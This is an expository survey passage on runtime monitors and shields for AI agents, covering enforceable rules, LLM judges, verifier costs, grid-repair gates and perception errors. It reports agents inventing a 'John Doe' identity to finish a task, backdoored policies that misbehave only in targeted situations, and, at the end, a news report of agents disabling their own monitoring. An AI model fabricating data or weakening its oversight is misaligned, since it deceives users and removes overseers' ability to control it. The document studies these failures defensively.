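Ray asks which rules a monitor could enforce even with perfect information. The monitor, which Ray calls a gate, must decide on each tool call before it runs and may never interfere with an agent that is following the rules. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense and the gate has enough memory to recognise a violation. Enforceable rules include daily payment caps and a ban on sending messages after the user withdraws permission.

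A gate that must allow or block each action immediately can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never arrive, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed it. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule.

Designers can often reword such a rule so that a monitor can enforce it, as with "confirm before paying." MENTOR does something similar with duties, since "never finish while a duty is open" is also a safety property. This rule keeps the agent from declaring the task done while a duty is open, but it can't make the agent do the work.

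Large rule sets also need checking for mistakes, such as a rule that can never apply. Ray shows that no program can do this for every rule set if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be compared with zero. If counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed limits, a program always can. This more limited language still covers spending caps, quotas and identity checks.

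#### When the gate has to guess

Enforcing a rule against emailing private information to strangers requires judging what counts as private. A language model making that judgment will miss some violations and block some harmless calls, and a stricter threshold reduces the misses but blocks more harmless calls. Ray sets the threshold from examples of known violations so that the chance of a miss stays below a chosen limit. For an episode of several steps, the basic method divides the limit by the number of steps, using Boole's inequality again.

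Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious. To certify a miss rate of at most 5%, every judge had to block everything. This was due more to the small sample than to the quality of the judges. Each calibration set held only 17 or 18 malicious examples, and the method needs at least 19 to certify 5% at any threshold that lets something through. When the limit was raised to 10%, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

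False alarms are common with fixed rules too. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an earlier test in which general-purpose monitoring rules caught about 70% of successful attacks but raised an alarm in 29% of harmless runs.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next, so we can't use logs from an unguarded agent to predict how much a gate will hurt performance. In Ray's example, two agents behave identically until a gate blocks them, and then one stops while the other proposes a new violation. To measure the effect, Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter agent through 949 episodes with each of two gates and with no gate. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The milder gate blocked 12% of calls and hardly affected task success, but the drop in successful attacks, to 3.2%, could have been chance.

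A runtime monitor doesn't necessarily make an agent less likely to attempt forbidden tool calls. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), enforcement cut leaks of protected data by 6 to 31 percentage points in all six models tested, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as without it.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

Completed tasks are a poor measure of how much a monitor reduces an agent's performance unless they are also safe. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with files and office tools, agents completed 94% of tasks, but 71% of the completed runs had crossed a safety boundary. Researchers therefore measure *safe success*, the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule.

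According to Dantas and colleagues' survey, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly without breaking a rule, because they found other ways to break the rules. Dantas and colleagues warn that this result comes from one study and needs replication. That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two fairly small models on τ-bench. In the guarded version, a second copy of the same model, called the verifier, checked each proposed call against the policy.

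It would be easy to conclude that blocking ruined the agents' work, but the results without a verifier were just as poor:

| Model | Tasks | All successes: no verifier | All successes: verifier | Safe successes: no verifier | Safe successes: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
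| GLM-4-9B | Shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was almost zero from the start, and the verifier left it unchanged or raised it slightly. Together, the planning and checking stages used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The 94% is the share of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals that the verifier stopped in the shop. Elsewhere the paper calls it a share of episodes, which would be a different quantity. In the same setting, nearly 94% of episodes contained an invented identifier. In one of them, a customer didn't want to give any personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

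The 94% interception rate can hardly include these inventions. If it did, the verifiers would have blocked about 16 proposals for every one that got through, but they rejected only a little more than one proposal per episode on average. The reason may be that the verifier was instructed always to approve calls that search for a customer, which is how the invented identities got in. This route was open from the start, so the agents didn't need to find a new unsafe one after a block.

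Sah and colleagues also blame the agents' failure to recover, since at most about a fifth of blocked episodes ended in success. But these models failed most tasks even when nothing was blocked. Episodes whose only error was a verifier rejection succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with no rejection or error. Raising the retry limit would have made little difference, because the agents that reached it had received the same objection each time.

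On the same two sets of tasks, Agent-C more than tripled the number that Qwen3-8B completed within the rules. But the studies define safety differently. Agent-C's example rule checks that the identified customer owns the order, but not that the customer supplied the email address. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in the session. An ordinary program could make that check, but they haven't tried it.

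Other studies also find that a monitor's effect on task success depends on what it blocks. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate a computer left the safe success rate at 62.2% and changed the outcome of only three runs, one for the worse. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small handwritten checks on a tool call's inputs and the database helped agents complete more tasks, because the checks blocked calls that would have corrupted records the agents could not repair.

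## What breaks the guarantee?

Most of the guarantees so far rest on the same induction: the agent starts in a recoverable state, and every permitted action leads to another one. The guarantee doesn't hold if the agent starts below the floor, or if its sensors or model are wrong. Even when the guarantee holds, the agent may never finish its task.

### Starting below the floor

An agent may inherit a violation, like the shopping agent whose cart was already far over budget, or an event outside the model may cause one. Suppose a storm leaves a power grid with two overloaded lines, A and B, each carrying 10 units too much. The agent can turn down a generator, which relieves A, or charge a battery, which relieves B, but each command changes only one device. If we write a state as (overload on A, overload on B), the repair is

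(10, 10) → (0, 10) → (0, 0).

A strict gate allows an action only if the next state is above the floor, which here means that nothing is overloaded. It blocks the generator command because B would still be overloaded, and it blocks the battery command because A would still be overloaded, so both overloads remain.

The safety value function V can't guide the system back above the floor, because it measures only the lowest margin of a run. Suppose a water tank holds 0.2 litres and the floor is 1 litre, so the margin is −0.8 litres. Refilling the tank and leaving it at 0.2 litres forever both give a lowest margin of −0.8 litres, so V is the same for both.

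A control barrier function does better, because its inequality h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η)h(s_t) also applies when h is negative. With h at −0.8 and η = 0.5, the next value must be at least −0.4 and the one after that at least −0.2. The filter therefore requires h to keep rising, though it never requires h to reach zero, and it permits no action if none can raise h that fast.

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that allows partial repairs. A language model, Qwen3-14B, controls a simulated power grid, and the gate first tests each proposed command on a copy of the simulator. The command passes if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than 5%. Both commands in the example pass, in either order. After a refusal, the model can propose another command, with at most three proposals per step and eight steps to clear the grid.

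The researchers compared this rule with three others, first on three scenarios and then on all 24 in their benchmark:

| The gate permits a command if | Repaired, 3 scenarios | Repaired, 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No line is overloaded afterwards | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| The total overload grows by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No new line becomes overloaded | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| No new line becomes overloaded and no overload grows by more than 5% (SiLR) | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

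Without a gate, the model repaired the grid in 1 of the 21 runs. The smaller comparison exaggerates SiLR's lead, since the gate on total overload succeeded in 43% of those runs but in 80% of the larger set. The benchmark also favours repair, because the researchers picked its 24 scenarios from a pool of 600 on the basis that a conventional planner could fully repair them in several actions.

A gate on the total overload fails because an improvement on one line can offset damage to another. A command that changes the overloads from (10, 10) to (19, 0.1) lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 but nearly doubles the overload on line A. Judging by the worst line also fails, because a change from (20, 0) to (9, 9) lowers the worst overload but overloads a second line. The smallest margin is therefore not enough to judge a repair, even though it is enough to state a floor on several requirements at once.

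Zhou and colleagues prove that no single number can replace their rule, because some states are better than others in one respect and worse in another, and using a single number would mean either ranking such states or treating them as equal. They also tested 120 cases in which a command shifted overload onto one line. The gate on total overload admitted 43 of these commands, the gate that checks only for newly overloaded lines admitted 11, and SiLR admitted none.

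SiLR's rule forbids replacing one severe overload with two mild ones, even though the mild ones may be less dangerous. It also blocks any repair that must first make one line much worse. All 689 repairable states tested with both voltage and line problems had an order of repairs that avoided this, but states in other systems may not. The rule's 5% allowance also compounds, so an overload could grow by 1.05^8 − 1, or 48%, over eight steps without breaking the rule.

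### Acceptable, recoverable and unrecoverable states

Rules about how to treat people also need a way to recover from violations. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that helps patients with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet. Each of its rules has a default and exceptions. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot by default explains why they have to wait, but if their glucose is low, it gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse.

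The researchers divide the robot's states into three regions:

- **Ethics-respectful:** no rule calls for a response.
- **Ethics-critical:** the robot's behaviour may be unacceptable, but the response that a rule requires would bring it back to the respectful region.
- **Ethics-disregarding:** the behaviour is unacceptable and no sequence of actions leads back.

An ethics-critical state may already be below the floor, so it is not "recoverable" in the sense a floor requires. The scheme tolerates lapses that the robot can correct, so it is weaker than a floor on every state.

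The robot ends up in the disregarding region if it has no rules, if its rules miss a case, or if it doesn't carry out the response a rule requires. A missing rule is the hardest to detect, because nothing triggers and the state looks respectful. One of the four experts who reviewed the draft rules noticed that they didn't cover a patient who complains during exercise. Flagging too many states as ethics-critical is mostly harmless. For example, one rule tells the robot to deliver the meal when the patient is ready, so an ordinary lunch begins in an ethics-critical state by definition.

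The researchers simulated the robot's sensing and actions, and the software chose the expected response in all 750 randomly generated situations, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. This shows that the software applied its rules correctly, but not that its responses would have resolved the problem for a patient.

### When no repair is certain

Sometimes an agent can recover only if someone else cooperates. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) studies robots that must reach a goal while a person may interfere. It calls a state *winning* if the robot can reach the goal whatever the person does, *losing* if it can't reach the goal even with help, and *pending* if the outcome depends on the person. For an agent below the safety floor, the goal would be any recoverable state.

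In a pending state, a planner that requires a guarantee returns no plan. Muvvala and colleagues suggest an *admissible* strategy instead. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well whatever the person does and better in at least one case.

Suppose a robot can mop up a spill alone using 10 units of energy. If it waits and a person brings a better mop, it will need only 3, but if nobody comes, the spill stays. Waiting is admissible because it beats working alone whenever the person helps. An admissible strategy can therefore rely on help that may not come, even when the robot has a guaranteed way to clean the spill. A stricter version, an *admissible winning* strategy, takes a guaranteed route wherever one exists and otherwise does its best. The researchers prove that such a strategy always exists, although it may have to remember how the robot reached its current state.

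The stricter version suits an agent below the floor better, but this theory counts only the robot's own costs. A designer who cares how much harm happens during the repair has to include that harm in the cost.

### Safe but never finished

An agent can satisfy a floor by doing nothing, as in the sealed water tank example, but doing nothing during a repair leaves the violation in place. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, tampered instructions told the model to make changes too small to repair the grid. SiLR allows such changes because they make nothing worse.

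The paper reports no safety failures in 60 runs with tampered instructions or readings. But a run counted as a failure only if the grid ended up worse than it would have without intervention or the system reported a recovery that hadn't happened, so a grid that simply stayed overloaded did not count.

A model can also stall without any tampering. In a second simulation, where the agent managed batteries in a group of buildings, Qwen3-14B completed all 15 repairs and Gemma 3 12B completed 10. In the scenario where Gemma failed, the gate admitted all of its proposals, but the model never took the final step.

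A designer could require every permitted command to lower the total overload by at least δ. Starting from a total of P, the agent can make at most P/δ such changes before the total reaches zero, so it can't make useless changes forever. It can still run out of good proposals, and a large δ would block small steps that help.

A deadline is another option. It replaces the liveness property "the overload eventually ends" with the safety property "the overload ends within five minutes", which a monitor with a timer can check. The agent may still miss the deadline, so the rule also needs a fallback. For example, if a patient is asleep at mealtime, the care robot must gently wake them within five minutes or alert the nurse.

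### Acting on a false picture of the world

A shield's calculations can be correct for a state that the agent isn't in. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, list several causes, including faulty or limited sensors, motors that don't do exactly what the agent commands, and simulators that differ from reality. Wrong smoothness assumptions and badly chosen scores also leave an agent safe in theory but not in practice.

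#### Adding the error to the floor

If a reading is never more than e away from the true score, an agent can stay above the floor by requiring every reading to be at least τ + e. To see the drawback, suppose the braking car can be 1 to 10 cells from the wall and move at speeds from 0 to 4, which makes 50 states. Its speed reading is exact, but its distance reading may be wrong by up to e cells.

With perfect readings, the car needs a distance of at least 1 + v(v − 1)/2 to stop in time. Adding the error to the floor means that the *reading* must be at least 1 + e + v(v − 1)/2. Since the reading may itself be e too low, the car is sure to pass the test only if the true distance is at least 1 + 2e + v(v − 1)/2. The error counts twice:

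| Largest error e | Distance needed at speed 0 or 1 | At speed 2 | At speed 3 | At speed 4 | States that always pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cells | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 40 |
| 1 cell | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| 2 cells | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 20 |

An error of up to 2 cells halves the number of states the car can count on using. The car would need a longer track to count on being allowed to travel at speed 4.

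A low reading can also make every action fail the test even when the car is safe. The shield should then brake, as in model predictive shielding, because the last action that passed the test left the car able to stop.

#### When the error has no fixed limit

A neural network that estimates position from camera images can be wrong by any amount. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) therefore replaces the network's single best guess with a set of possible states. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set.

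In a simulated taxiway test, a small robot with a camera stood in for an aircraft that had to follow the centre line. Higher confidence levels led to fewer failures but larger sets of possible states, so the agent more often got stuck because no action was safe for every state in the set. At 95% confidence, it completed more runs than an agent whose shield used only the network's best estimate, but at 99% and above it completed fewer.

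The chosen probability holds only if later images resemble those used to calibrate the sets. A shield changes where the agent goes, and therefore which images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues leave this problem open.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating how often the network gives each answer in each true state. These frequencies don't depend on how often the agent visits that state. The shield also uses the agent's history. One image may fit several positions, but earlier images and actions make some of them unlikely. The shield keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state, and updates it at every step.

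The network's error rates are estimated from limited data, so the strict version of this shield considers every belief that fits a plausible range of rates. It permits an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe under all of those beliefs. The table compares this version with a simpler one that uses only the best estimate of the rates. The table shows each version at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. "Worst-case" means error rates that the researchers chose from the plausible range to cause as many failures as possible.

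| Task | Error rates | Simple: failed | Simple: stuck | Strict: failed | Strict: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Typical | 35.5% | 15.5% | 25.5% | 21.5% |
| Taxiing | Worst-case | 37.5% | 14% | 27% | 34.5% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Typical | 16% | 52% | 6% | 80% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Worst-case | 12% | 56% | 8% | 78% |

The strict shield failed less often in every row, though each figure comes from only 200 runs and the difference in the last row could be chance. On the obstacle task it completed 14% of runs, compared with 32% for the simple shield. In a separate taxiing test, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs but got stuck in 85.5%, while the strict belief-based shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

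Getting stuck is acceptable for an aircraft on a taxiway, because it can stop and wait for a person, but not for one in the air. The proven guarantee also weakens quickly as a run gets longer. If every permitted action has at least a 95% chance of being safe, the lower bound on the chance that a 20-step taxiing run stays safe is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

### Tampering

Someone may also deliberately falsify the agent's observations. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) shows that even optimal policies for safe reinforcement learning are vulnerable to this. One likely reason is that the policy with the highest reward often operates close to its safety limit, so a small error in its observations can push it past that limit. Training with altered observations made policies better at satisfying their constraints.

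Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, extend this defence to disturbances that build up over time. Their method learns a pessimistic estimate of future cost:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γE[max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′)],

where c is the cost of the current step and Ω(s′) is the set of actions that the policy might take in s′ if its observation were wrong by up to a set amount. Training then tries to keep this worst-case cost within the limit. Across four tasks, the method cut the cost under attack by a factor of up to about 190, and raised reward by a factor of up to 1.34. These are the best results, not averages, and a ratio can become very large when the remaining cost is close to zero. The limit also applies to expected total cost, not to every state.

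Corrupted training is harder to detect, because the policy can behave well until a particular situation arises. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a policy that averaged a cost of 22.9 in normal use, within its limit of 25, but 55.2 in the situation the attack targeted. They know of no defence against this kind of attack.

A shield with its own model is a promising answer because it checks actions the same way however the policy was produced. SiLR's gate, for example, uses only the simulator, so tampering with the language model's instructions or the text that describes the grid to it can't change the gate's verdict. On a real grid, though, the simulator would depend on measurements that someone could falsify.

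Zhou and colleagues also assume that an attacker can't modify the gate or the simulator. The agent must not be able to modify them either, since OpenAI agents have taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).
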